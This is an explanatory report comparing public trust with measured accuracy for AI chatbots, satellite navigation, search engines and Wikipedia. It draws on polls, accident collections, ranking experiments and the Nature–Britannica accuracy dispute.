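(0.14 × 80%) + (0.12 × 73%) + (0.23 × 56%) + (0.51 × 20%) = 43%

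The same calculation with November's shares gives 50%, the figure NORC reported. On this account, people who started using AI or used it more came to trust it as much as others who used it equally often, which raised the national average by seven points in seven months.

But people may instead have chosen to use AI because they already trusted it. About 13% of adults started using it between April and November. If they had trusted AI all along at the same rate as November's users, about 68%, then 32% of April's non-users trusted AI's information. That figure would have fallen to 20% by November only because the people who left the group were more trusting than those who stayed. Nobody would have changed their mind, and average trust would have been 50% in both months. Trust and use could still rise together under this account if something else, such as a friend's recommendation, raised people's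 trust before they tried AI.

Both accounts predict the same answers in November, so November's survey can't distinguish between them. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible but can't be established by measuring trust once. Other surveys show the same pattern and have the same limitation. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found that people who used AI more often trusted it more, even after adjusting for age, education and other differences. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found the same pattern among 115 users, but also that people with more technical knowledge were more cautious.

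Some of the link between using AI and trusting it may come from who uses it. In NORC's data, 61% of Americans with a bachelor's degree trust AI's information, compared with 41% of those with a high-school education or less, and graduates are also much more likely to use AI. Better understanding doesn't seem to explain daily users' trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults, but daily users judged only 49% of statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for all adults.

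The Quinnipiac polls count against the idea that using AI makes people trust it much more. The share of Americans who used AI for research rose by 14 points in a year, while trust in AI's information stayed flat. If using AI had raised new users' trust as much as NORC's figures allow, overall trust should have risen by several points, unless something else pushed it down or Quinnipiac's stricter question missed the change.

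Selection can also make trust appear to fall. If people who start using AI trust it less than established users but more than the remaining non-users, average trust falls in both groups even though nobody has lost trust. A company that surveys only its own customers could mistake the lower average among its users for a reaction to its latest model.

To separate selection from persuasion, researchers have to ask the same people about both trust and use several times. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* did this with 1,294 people during the 2022 French election and found a selection effect, in which trust in a news outlet led people to use it more. An experiment would separate the two more clearly. Researchers could give AI tools to a random half of a group of willing non-users and, six months later, compare how accurate each half expects the tools to be.

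### News and jobs

People who have never used AI judge it largely by what they hear. Users hear the same stories, and news of AI failures is a poor guide to how often AI fails. In the tally model, someone who uses a system that is right 95% of the time, and weights every experience equally, will settle at 95% trust. If they also read one story about a failure for every twenty uses, and count it as a failure they experienced themselves, they will settle at about 90%.

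Even good news may not build much trust. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment in which 744 Americans read excerpts from news articles about advances in AI, while 747 others read about non-AI advances on the same topics. Those who read about AI trusted the developments much less. The difference was largest for dating and relationships and smallest for medicine, and it didn't depend on how much people already knew. Fear, excitement, perceived benefits to society and understanding explained about 90% of the difference in medicine but only about half in linguistics. The experiment shows a reaction to AI as a subject, but because the two groups read about different things, it doesn't show whether the articles raised or lowered anyone's trust.

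Opinion can move quickly when AI is in the news. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, but 46% favourably and 45% unfavourably by early October. AI's reliability can't have changed much in a month. Sampling error could account for part of the shift in opinion, and people were hearing both good and bad news about AI at the time, so it is hard to say which stories were responsible.

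Fear for jobs can grow as people come to think AI is more competent. According to Opinion Today, a newsletter about polling, Pew Research Center found in 2026 that worry about job losses was rising and that young adults were increasingly wary of AI. Yet in NORC's survey a few months earlier, 55% of adults under 30 trusted AI's information, a larger share than among adults overall. A young accountant might fear AI because she expects it to get the accounts right. If she tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI, her answer could easily be mistaken for a low estimate of its accuracy.

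### Party

Party loyalty has changed Americans' opinions of AI in ways that its accuracy can't explain. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the Rutgers-led survey had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed, at 46%. Members of both parties have access to the same chatbots, so better or worse answers should have moved their confidence in roughly the same direction.

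Views of AI companies have shifted in a similar way. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point. Earlier in 2026, the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute may have helped its reputation among Democrats.

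The Washington Times (2026) links the growing partisan divide over AI to a new administration that promotes AI and has cut regulation. Trust in government has also shifted along party lines. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Many people may be judging AI partly by which politicians support it.

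The Rutgers question concerns the public interest, and other recent questions that divide the parties are about danger. For example, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. These questions don't show whether Democrats now expect more wrong answers from chatbots. A forecaster who has to use them should at least follow each party separately, because a change of president could reverse the parties' positions again while the national average stays near 46%.

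## Trust and accuracy in satellite navigation

Drivers have been following directions from satellite navigation devices, or sat-navs, for more than twenty years, so the record of trust and accuracy is much longer than it is for chatbots. A sat-nav works out its position from the signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that the US government runs. It places that position on a digital map, and its software chooses a route. Each of these parts can fail separately, although people often call all of this "GPS accuracy". A device can locate a lorry to within two metres and still direct it under a bridge that is too low, if the map doesn't include the bridge's height.

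### The position fix

During the 1990s the US government deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate so that adversaries could not get its full benefit. It officially committed only to 95% of positions falling within 100 metres of the true one. Performance was better than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which monitors GPS, reported an average of 28 metres for eight sites in its *Global Positioning System (GPS) Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Performance Analysis Report* (1999).

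In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) announced that Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of GPS signals, would end at midnight on 1 May. He said that civilians would be able to find locations "up to 10 times more accurately". *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* shows a sevenfold improvement at a reference station in Kentucky. Existing receivers improved at once, so nobody had to buy a new device (*Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability*, 2001).

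Later gains were much smaller. An archived version of *GPS Accuracy*, a US government web page, shows that the error in the satellites' signals fell from 1.6 metres in 2001 to 0.8 in 2013. The FAA's 2025 report gives figures for individual sites, ranging from 1.6 metres in Minneapolis to 7.9 in Honolulu.

| Date | Where | 95% of positions fell within |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | Average of eight US and Canadian sites | 28 m |
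| 1 May 2000 | Erlanger, Kentucky | 45 m |
| 3 May 2000 | Erlanger, Kentucky | 6.3 m |
| April–June 2016 | FAA receivers, all readings combined | 2.2 m |
| July–September 2025 | Median of 26 sites in and around North America | 2.7 m |

The table doesn't show that GPS has got worse since 2016, because only the two Kentucky rows are directly comparable. The receivers are also high-quality ones at fixed sites. According to the current version of *GPS Accuracy*, a smartphone is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky, and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. That is usually enough to tell which road a car is on, but not always which of two parallel roads.

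In May 2000, GPS accuracy improved sevenfold overnight on devices people already owned. This would have been an ideal time to study how quickly trust follows reliability, but no pollster seems to have asked drivers about their trust before and after the change.

### Maps and routes

*GPS Accuracy* also says that when a device misleads someone, the GPS hardware is often working and the mapping software is at fault. It lists wrongly drawn maps, missing roads, mislabelled businesses and badly estimated street addresses. There seems to be no equivalent of the FAA's quarterly reports for these errors, so nobody can compile a similar table for maps.

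Missing roads are probably no longer the main problem with digital maps. *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery* (2021) cites a 2015 comparison in which OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, had more road than official estimates in 154 of 233 countries and territories. This is only a rough test, because a map can exceed an estimate that is too low and still lack roads. The harder task is keeping up with changes, including some 30,000 km of new road each year in the US alone. *Map matching when the map is wrong* (2018) calls errors "ubiquitous" in digital maps for this reason, and also lists closures, wrong turn restrictions and vandalism.

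Digital maps seem to be less reliable about the details of roads than about which roads exist. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) checked OpenStreetMap's freeways in Orange County, California, and found 20 errors in the number of lanes but only three ramps that had to be added or deleted. Freeways are among the most heavily used roads, so the map may well be less accurate for country lanes.

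J.D. Power, a market research company, surveyed 14,384 people with factory-fitted sat-navs (Automotive Fleet, *J.D. Power and Associates Reports*, 2007). Nearly 60% had had a problem, most often with route accuracy, missing map data or addresses, but only 5% thought it bad enough to take the car in for service. In the 2011 survey, owners reported 33 cases of an address the device couldn't find and 24 of an indirect route for every 100 systems, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The surveys didn't count journeys, so they don't give a success rate.

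A sat-nav can choose a poor route even when its map is perfect, and it is often unclear which route would have been right. A writer for FleetOwner, a trade magazine, describes two relatives who used their sat-navs in the same car and asked both for the shortest route to the same place. The devices chose different routes, so at least one was wrong unless the distances were equal. Most drivers use only one device, so they have no second route to compare and never discover such errors.

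A good route may save only a modest amount of time. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* cites a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics, in which drivers who kept to their usual routes spent up to 7% longer travelling than those who took the fastest routes. The benefit also depends on how many other people follow the same advice. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using recommendations from leading providers. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic converged on fewer roads, and the savings in carbon emissions shrank and in some cases reversed. Reliance on the advice can therefore change its quality, which makes it harder to measure the two separately.

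### What drivers have told pollsters

Newspapers and trade magazines have reported many polls about sat-navs, usually from a company's press release.

| Poll | Sponsor's business | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim, 2010 | Car auctions | One Briton in eight trusted their sat-nav, and over a third had got lost using one |
| Swinton, 2011 | Insurance | 79% of 3,000 UK drivers had defied their sat-nav, and 63% kept a map in the car |
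| Michelin, 2013 | Tyres, maps and travel guides | 63% of US drivers who had used GPS said it had led them astray, 4.4 times on average |
| mytaxi, 2017 | Taxi app | 52% of users "switched off" and paid little or no attention to road signs |
| Caravan Guard, 2020 | Insurance | Almost a third of UK motorists didn't trust their sat-nav, and 83% had received wrong directions |
| RAC, 2026 | Breakdown cover | 91% of 1,601 UK drivers used a sat-nav, and 89% of users sometimes ignored it |

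Several sponsors stood to gain from doubts about sat-navs. In Low's *Most Drivers Who Used GPS Got Lost, Michelin Survey Finds*, a Michelin director recommends carrying a printed map, which Michelin sells. IBTimes UK's *Study reveals the major problem with using a sat nav* notes that mytaxi's black-cab drivers are known for navigating from memory. The RAC's spokesperson suggested planning journeys with the RAC's own app, according to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*. The figures may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise.

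Each pollster seems to have asked a different question, so the table can't show a trend. FleetOwner reports the share of people who trusted their sat-nav, while Caravan Guard's *Almost one in four drivers say their sat nav caused an accident* reports the share who said they didn't. As with polls on AI, a large group who neither trusted nor distrusted their sat-nav could account for most of the apparent rise in trust from one in eight in 2010 to about two-thirds in 2020.

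The wording also shifts within reports of a single poll. LACar's *ANARCHY IN THE UK* (2011) reports that 79% of drivers in Swinton's survey "have defied" their sat-nav, then that 83% of men and 74% of women "regularly" do so. The 79% is about midway between the figures for men and women, so all three probably come from one question. Silicon Republic's report used only "regularly", so a driver who had ignored an instruction only once could have been described as doing so regularly.

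Michelin's figure of 4.4 wrong or confusing directions covers an unknown number of trips, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The rate would be about 2% for someone who had used GPS on 200 journeys, but 22% for someone who had used it on 20.

The RAC's most quoted result is that overruling the sat-nav helped 84% of the drivers who did it. This is a share of drivers, so it doesn't show how often overruling the sat-nav helped. Drivers also choose when to overrule it, presumably when they have information it lacks, such as when the local school finishes. They rarely learn how long the suggested route would have taken. The result is compatible with a sat-nav that is nearly always right, and with the Rio finding that drivers' habitual routes are slower.

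J.D. Power's study of US vehicle owners is one of the few surveys repeated every year, but it measures satisfaction instead of trust. *Vehicle Owners Ask for Smartphone Integration and Better Voice Controls* (2013) reports that average satisfaction fell from 694 points out of 1,000 in 2011 to 681 in 2012. Menus and voice commands frustrated owners most, and smartphones had raised their expectations, so the decline does not show that they trusted the directions less.

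### When drivers followed bad directions

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from accidents. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues contacted police forces and safety agencies, found that none kept a suitable record of them, and built one from newspapers. They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles, which yielded 158 incidents after they removed duplicates and opinion columns. Two researchers with degrees in geography and computer science classified each incident by type, seriousness and cause.

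Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In another 31 the vehicle got stuck or stranded, and 25 were long detours, including one by a group of skiers who set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in Plagne, 715 km away. Seven drivers travelled on the wrong side of the road and five trespassed. Across all the incidents, 52 people died. One was a Canadian man who was travelling with his wife and chose his device's "shortest" route across rural Nevada. The route left them stranded for 49 days.

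The researchers could identify a technological cause in 120 cases:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong details about a road | 64 |
| Unclear spoken or visual instructions | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained choice of route | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
| Place name or address at the wrong point on the map | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads and other map features | 5 |

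Missing or wrong details about roads contributed to 53% of these cases. Thirty of the 64 involved physical features such as a road's surface or width, and 17 involved the height of a bridge or other obstacle. None of the incidents involved an error in the position fix, the part of the system with the best official statistics.

More than half of the crashes in the news stories involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative US sample of police reports. Drivers in the news stories were also much more likely to hit a wall, building or low bridge, as one would expect if sat-navs were sending them down unsuitable roads.

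These figures don't show how often sat-navs cause accidents. To calculate a rate, Lin and colleagues would need the number of journeys people made with a sat-nav, which they didn't have, and a complete count of incidents. They acknowledge that they don't know what share of incidents their collection includes, and that newspapers may favour fatal ones. For comparison, they would also need to know how often drivers with paper maps got stranded or hit bridges. The collection is also an imperfect list of overtrust cases, because distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, and a driver who hits a cyclist while zooming in on the screen is distracted rather than too trusting of the directions.

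*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) later used the same approach to look for harm to other people. It screened 3,052 articles from 2010 to 2023 and found 90 separate incidents, 50 of them in the UK. Congestion was the most common complaint, with 34 cases, followed by heavy lorries on unsuitable roads, with 21. Only nine involved accidents. In many cases the device had probably done what its user wanted, which was to avoid a traffic jam. People living along the shortcut were harmed, but not because the user trusted the device too much. In *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work, Schade says that such a search indicates how society perceives a problem. It doesn't measure how common the problem is.

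Official counts don't show how often drivers go wrong by relying on sat-navs. Heart's *More people driving the wrong way down motorways* (2024) reports 988 incidents involving oncoming vehicles on England's motorways in the year to November 2024, up from 858 the year before. The AA, a motoring organisation, attributed some of them to drivers blindly following sat-navs, but didn't say how many.

### Why reliance grew while doubts remained

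Drivers never entirely trusted sat-navs, but they came to rely on them because they were useful. In Michelin's 2013 poll, 40% of Americans still preferred maps or printed directions for unfamiliar places, while 49% preferred a GPS device, phone or tablet. By 2026, 91% of British drivers in the RAC's survey used a sat-nav, though 53% did so only occasionally. The polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't measure how much reliance on sat-navs grew, but it almost certainly did grow.

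People also use sat-navs most when they most need help finding their way. *Driving with Guidance* (2023) cites research in which drivers used navigation often in unfamiliar surroundings and only moderately in places they knew well. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that older people with a poorer sense of direction relied on sat-navs more. Without a sat-nav, even an imperfect one, such drivers may get lost or stay at home.

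This helps to explain how 89% of users can sometimes ignore their sat-nav while, in mytaxi's poll, half admit to ignoring road signs. A driver may overrule the device near home, where she knows a better way, and follow it without question in an unfamiliar city. Distrust of the alternatives matters too. Road Safety GB's *Drivers say 'road ahead closed' signs are 'uninformative'* describes another RAC survey, in which 52% of drivers who didn't follow official diversion signs said they just followed their sat-nav.

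No one has compared the success rate drivers expect from sat-navs with a measured one, so we don't know whether drivers as a group overtrust them. The incidents show only that some drivers followed particular instructions they should have rejected, which can happen even when drivers' expectations are accurate on average. A driver can know how often her sat-nav is right and still follow its bad directions unless something warns her about them, just as Ben judged the chatbot's overall accuracy correctly but caught none of its mistakes.

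Drivers often get no warning of a sat-nav's mistake until it is too late. They notice most traffic jams and wrong addresses, but a road with no recorded surface or bridge height looks like any other on the screen. Where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the people involved were local, 78% of incidents involved people from outside the area, who were least able to spot the mistake. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and had assumed the road was fine. But people use sat-navs more away from home, so the 78% figure doesn't prove that strangers are more likely to be misled on any given journey.

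Errors in road details may cause more accidents than missing roads partly because, as the Orange County check suggests, they are more common. But each remaining error could become more dangerous as errors become rarer, since a driver who has followed hundreds of good instructions has little reason to check the next one. This explanation fits the incidents well, but nobody can test it because there is no count of map errors and there are no repeated surveys of trust. The same lack of data makes sat-navs less useful as a base rate for forecasts about AI.

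## Trust and accuracy in search engines and Wikipedia

Pollsters have asked better questions about search engines and Wikipedia than about sat-navs. Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question about search engines in 2004 and 2012. In 2014, YouGov asked British people separately about Wikipedia's accuracy and its authors' honesty. Accuracy is harder to establish, since a search engine has no single error rate and the best-known test of Wikipedia covers 42 science articles from 2005.

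### What searchers told Pew

For Fallows's *Search Engine Users* (2005), a Pew report, interviewers telephoned 2,200 American adults in May and June 2004. Among those who used search engines, 68% called them a fair and unbiased source of information and 19% did not, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet Users Are Very Happy With Their Experiences Searching The Internet* (2005). Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012) compares the 2004 results with a survey from February 2012:

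| | 2004 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who search on a given day | 30% | 59% |
| Searchers who use Google most often | 47% | 83% |
| Searchers who call search engines fair and unbiased | 68% | 66% |
| Searchers who are very confident in their own search skills | 48% | 56% |
| Searchers who always find what they are looking for | 17% | 29% |

Daily use of search engines nearly doubled and searchers became more confident, but their opinion of search engines' fairness hardly changed on average. Opinions may still have changed within some groups. In 2012, 72% of searchers under 30 thought search engines were fair, compared with 54% of those aged 65 and over. If many older people started searching between the surveys, they would have pulled the average down even if everyone else had become more trusting.

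A search engine could also be unfair but accurate, for example if it favoured its owner's shopping site but returned correct opening hours. In 2012, Pew also asked searchers how much of the information in search results was accurate or trustworthy. 28% said all or almost all of it, and another 45% said most. The report gives no 2004 figure for this question, so it can't show a trend.

Pew's 2012 accuracy question comes closer to an expected success rate than most trust polls do, because "most" at least means more than half. Any comparison with AI is rough, but AI users are the fairest match because Pew asked only people who use search engines. Quinnipiac found that 21% of Americans trust AI's information at least most of the time. Even if all of them had used AI for research, they would make up only about 41% of the people who had. The equivalent figure in Pew's survey was 73%. Searchers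 seem to have trusted search engines a good deal more than today's AI users trust AI, although the two questions differ a little.

Searchers did notice some failures. Four in ten told Pew that they had found conflicting information and couldn't tell which was correct, and about a third had noticed that their results lacked critical information. Other failures must have gone unnoticed, because a searcher who finds a plausible page and stops there will count the search as a success, even if a much better page ranked eleventh.

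Another reason for the high confidence, according to Fallows, was that searchers "set themselves up so it's difficult to fail". She noted that popular culture and news events dominated the most common searches of 2004. A search engine can easily find a film star's fan site, so reliability in use was high partly because people searched for easy things. Their trust may have been about right for those searches but too high for a question about a rare disease.

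### Do searchers follow the ranking?

Pew measured stated trust, while *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) measured reliance by secretly changing the order of Google's results. American college students did ten search tasks while the researchers tracked their eye movements. One group saw the results in Google's order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when the summaries of lower results were more relevant to the task.

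Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, appear to describe the same experiment and give the click counts. The tasks included finding the home page of the statistician Michael Jordan and locating the tallest mountain in New York. Judges who had not taken part decided which summaries looked more promising. The table below combines the group that saw Google's order with the group that saw the top two results swapped. It includes only pages where a student clicked only one of the top two links.

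| Link the judges preferred | Clicked the first | Clicked the second | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Second | 15 | 9 | 63% |

A student who followed only the ranking would have clicked the first link every time, while one who ignored the ranking and agreed with the judges would have clicked the second link in all 24 cases in the bottom row. The students clicked the second link more often when it was better, but still chose the worse one in 15 of those 24 cases. The percentages are rough because the numbers are small and come from only a few students, who each contributed several clicks.

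The students may not have trusted Google too much. On the pages in Google's own order, the judges preferred the first link 36 times and the second 20 times, so a student who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked the better link 64% of the time by taking the first. Favouring the top result was a sensible habit that failed when researchers altered the page, which none of the students suspected.

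People respond to poor rankings, but not enough to make up for them. Students who saw the reversed page looked at more of the results, and the average position of the links they clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0, but Pan and colleagues report that they were still less successful than the other students. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that when they placed the right result low on the page, people spent longer searching and found it less often.

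Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). When the page was in its original order, the top result received up to 80% of first clicks. When the researchers moved that result to second place, it still received about 55%, and when they moved it to the bottom, about 50%. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked.

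The title suggests that trust in Google had fallen, but differences between the experiments could explain the result. Most of the German students were studying library and information science or related subjects, and may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the relevance of each result themselves after finishing the task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but by then many students would have known which page held the answer and may therefore have rated its summary higher. This would make relevance look more important than it was when they clicked.

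People may also click on a result without believing it. In the three experiments on Covid-19 searches in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), participants chose a result and then rated how trustworthy several results seemed. For accurate information, a result's rank was unrelated to its rating, and people strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high. Perhaps people click the top link because it is the quickest to try, then judge it by its content. This habit would protect them from some false pages, but it wouldn't help them find good pages further down. It may also work less well for subjects with less public discussion than Covid-19.

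### Why search has no single error rate

A search engine returns a list and leaves the choice to the user, so its success rate depends on how the results are counted. Suppose 100 people search for the safe dose of a medicine. The top result is correct for 80 of them, at least one result on the first page is correct for 97, and 70% of all the results on those pages are correct. The 80% figure suits someone who always takes the top result, while 97% suits a pharmacist who can recognise the right answer, much as pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts.

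A search result can also be relevant without being true. A page claiming that the moon landings were fake is a good result for someone researching conspiracy theories but a bad one for a child writing about Apollo 11. Even relevance is partly a matter of opinion. When two of the judges used by Joachims and colleagues each preferred one summary to another, they disagreed in 10% to 18% of cases, so no search engine could match every judge's preferences.

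Researchers tend to study one type of search and one type of failure. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) looked for spam in product recommendations. They ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they also used ChatNoir, a research search engine with a much simpler ranking method.

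They looked in particular for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers buy something. A site that depends on commissions has a reason to work on ranking high in search results instead of testing products.

| | Google, via Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Pages classified as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
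| Spam sites among the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in a large general web collection had affiliate links, so all the engines returned far more of these pages than expected by chance. Some of this is inevitable, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, which often contain such links. ChatNoir returned less affiliate marketing but also fewer reviews. More worryingly, higher-ranked pages within the top 20 had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

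According to the paper's abstract, the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but the shares in the table are all below half. The claim may be true only of review pages. Affiliate links are also an imperfect sign of bad advice, since honest reviewers can earn commissions too. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't buy the products, so they can't say how often a page recommended a poor one.

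The researchers also didn't find a steady decline in Google's results, which had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Several spam sites disappeared after Google updated its ranking system, but pages with many affiliate links gradually returned between updates. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. On all three engines, however, the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive, which the researchers take as a sign of declining quality. They conclude that search companies and spammers are in a constant struggle in which neither keeps the advantage for long.

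This struggle makes search unlike satellite navigation, since nobody redesigns streets to mislead a sat-nav. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search engine optimisation, meaning changes intended to raise their ranking. They also cite studies in which ordinary German users were largely unaware of this practice and people who knew less about search engines tended to trust Google more. Good pages can use optimisation too, so the 80% figure doesn't measure quality. But a user who treats a high rank as a neutral recommendation overlooks the work many sites do to raise their rank.

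No one can calculate a trust gap from these studies, because Pew asked about search results in general ten years before Bevendorff and colleagues started counting affiliate links on product pages. People could have been right to trust most of their search results in 2012 and still trust the results of a search for headphones too much in 2022.

It is also hard to say how trust in search engines changed after 2012. YouGov (2026) found in May that 29% of Americans had used search engines to get news in the past month, and 6% had used AI chatbots. Its article covers trust in dozens of news outlets but gives no figure for trust in search engines. A new poll might not be comparable with Pew's, since Google now puts AI-written answers above some of its results.

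### Nature's test of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's accuracy is easier to test than a search engine's, because an expert can read an article and list its mistakes. Wikipedia's critics were sure that experts would find many. *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*, a timeline of the dispute, records that Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Encyclopædia Britannica, published "The Faith-Based Encyclopedia" in 2004. McHenry argued that an encyclopaedia that anyone could edit could never ensure its reliability.

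In December 2005, the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica by the journalist Jim Giles. Nature's staff chose topics from a wide range of sciences and sent 50 pairs of entries from the two websites to experts, who didn't know which encyclopaedia each entry came from. The experts returned 42 usable reviews, and the staff counted the factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements the reviewers had found.

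| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |
| Inaccuracies in the entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev | 19 | 8 |

Nature announced that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica on science. Britannica's owners replied in March 2006 with a 20-page open letter. They emailed 5,000 customers about it and planned half-page newspaper advertisements, according to The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006).

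Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) calls *Nature*'s 2005 comparison of Britannica and Wikipedia worthless and demands a retraction. It first objects to the headline claim that Wikipedia comes close to Britannica in accuracy, since Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Both descriptions fit the data, because the difference was about one inaccuracy per article, which may seem small to a casual reader but large to a company whose business depends on accuracy.

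The letter's other objections are more serious:

- **Wrong texts.** Some entries came from Britannica's yearbook or its student encyclopaedia.
- **Partial texts.** One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and then listed omissions that the full article covered. Another saw passages from two articles that Nature's staff had joined together.
- **Unchecked reviewers.** Nature accepted its experts' criticisms without verifying them. One wanted the Italian town of Crotone spelled "Crotona", but Britannica had used the preferred spelling.
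- **Matters of opinion.** Reviewers counted editorial choices as omissions, such as leaving a chemical equation out of an article for general readers.

Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that it had meant to compare the two websites, and that Britannica's site had supplied the yearbook and student entries when staff looked up the chosen topics. It had used excerpts from both encyclopaedias to keep the lengths comparable. It admitted that some of the reviewers' criticisms might be wrong, but argued that this applied equally to Wikipedia because the reviewers didn't know which encyclopaedia they were reading. It noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

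Nature has a good argument about unchecked reviewers. If half the criticisms of each encyclopaedia were wrong, the totals would drop to about 81 and 62, and Wikipedia would still have a third more inaccuracies. But hiding the source doesn't fix the problem with partial texts, because a reviewer who sees a twentieth of an article will report false omissions no matter who wrote it. Nature's reply doesn't give the number of excerpts from each encyclopaedia. If Britannica had more long articles that needed cutting, its true lead over Wikipedia was larger than the test showed.

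The study is more useful for comparing the two encyclopaedias than for estimating their error rates. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* shows that topics with more errors in one encyclopaedia tended to have more in the other, with a correlation of 0.57. This may be because some topics are harder to write about or some reviewers are stricter. Sending both entries to the same reviewer makes the comparison fairer, but a strict reviewer will still report more errors in both.

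Turning the counts into success rates would also require the number of statements in each article, which Nature didn't report. If the average article made 100 statements that a reader might look up, and each inaccuracy were one false statement, Wikipedia would be right about 96% of the time and Britannica 97%. With 50 statements per article, the figures would be 92% and 94%. Both calculations understate accuracy, because the counts include omissions, which aren't false statements. Someone checking one date would seldom notice a difference between the two encyclopaedias, but someone who copied a whole Wikipedia article would copy about four inaccuracies on average.

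Nature's result also can't be applied to Wikipedia as a whole, then or now. The study covered only science, not politics or living people, where articles depend on different sources and attract different vandals. Several reviewers found the Wikipedia entry they read badly organised, which the error count didn't measure. The count also excluded how quickly an encyclopaedia can be updated, which the information scientist Michael Twidale told Nature was Wikipedia's greatest strength. Both encyclopaedias corrected some of the 42 articles soon after the study.

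### Trust in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's best-known scandal came just before Nature's study. On 29 November 2005, John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Senator Robert Kennedy, wrote in USA Today about a false Wikipedia biography of him, which suggested that he might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. About two weeks later, news organisations around the world reported that Wikipedia was almost as accurate as Britannica.

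Pew's published figures on Wikipedia use start in February 2007 and YouGov's trust figures are from 2014, so neither can show whether the hoax reduced trust. Even with a monthly poll, it would have been hard to separate the effects of the hoax and the study. They also tested different things, since a malicious edit to one biography is weak evidence about the average chemistry article, and good average accuracy does not help someone harmed by such an edit.

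Wikipedia use grew in the years after the hoax. In a separate 2005 survey of about 1,000 Nature authors, more than 70% had heard of Wikipedia, but only 17% of those consulted it every week. Pew Research Center found that the share of all American adults who looked things up on Wikipedia rose from 25% in February 2007 to 42% in May 2010. Growth in internet access explains only a little of this increase, because the share among internet users also rose, from about 35% to 53%.

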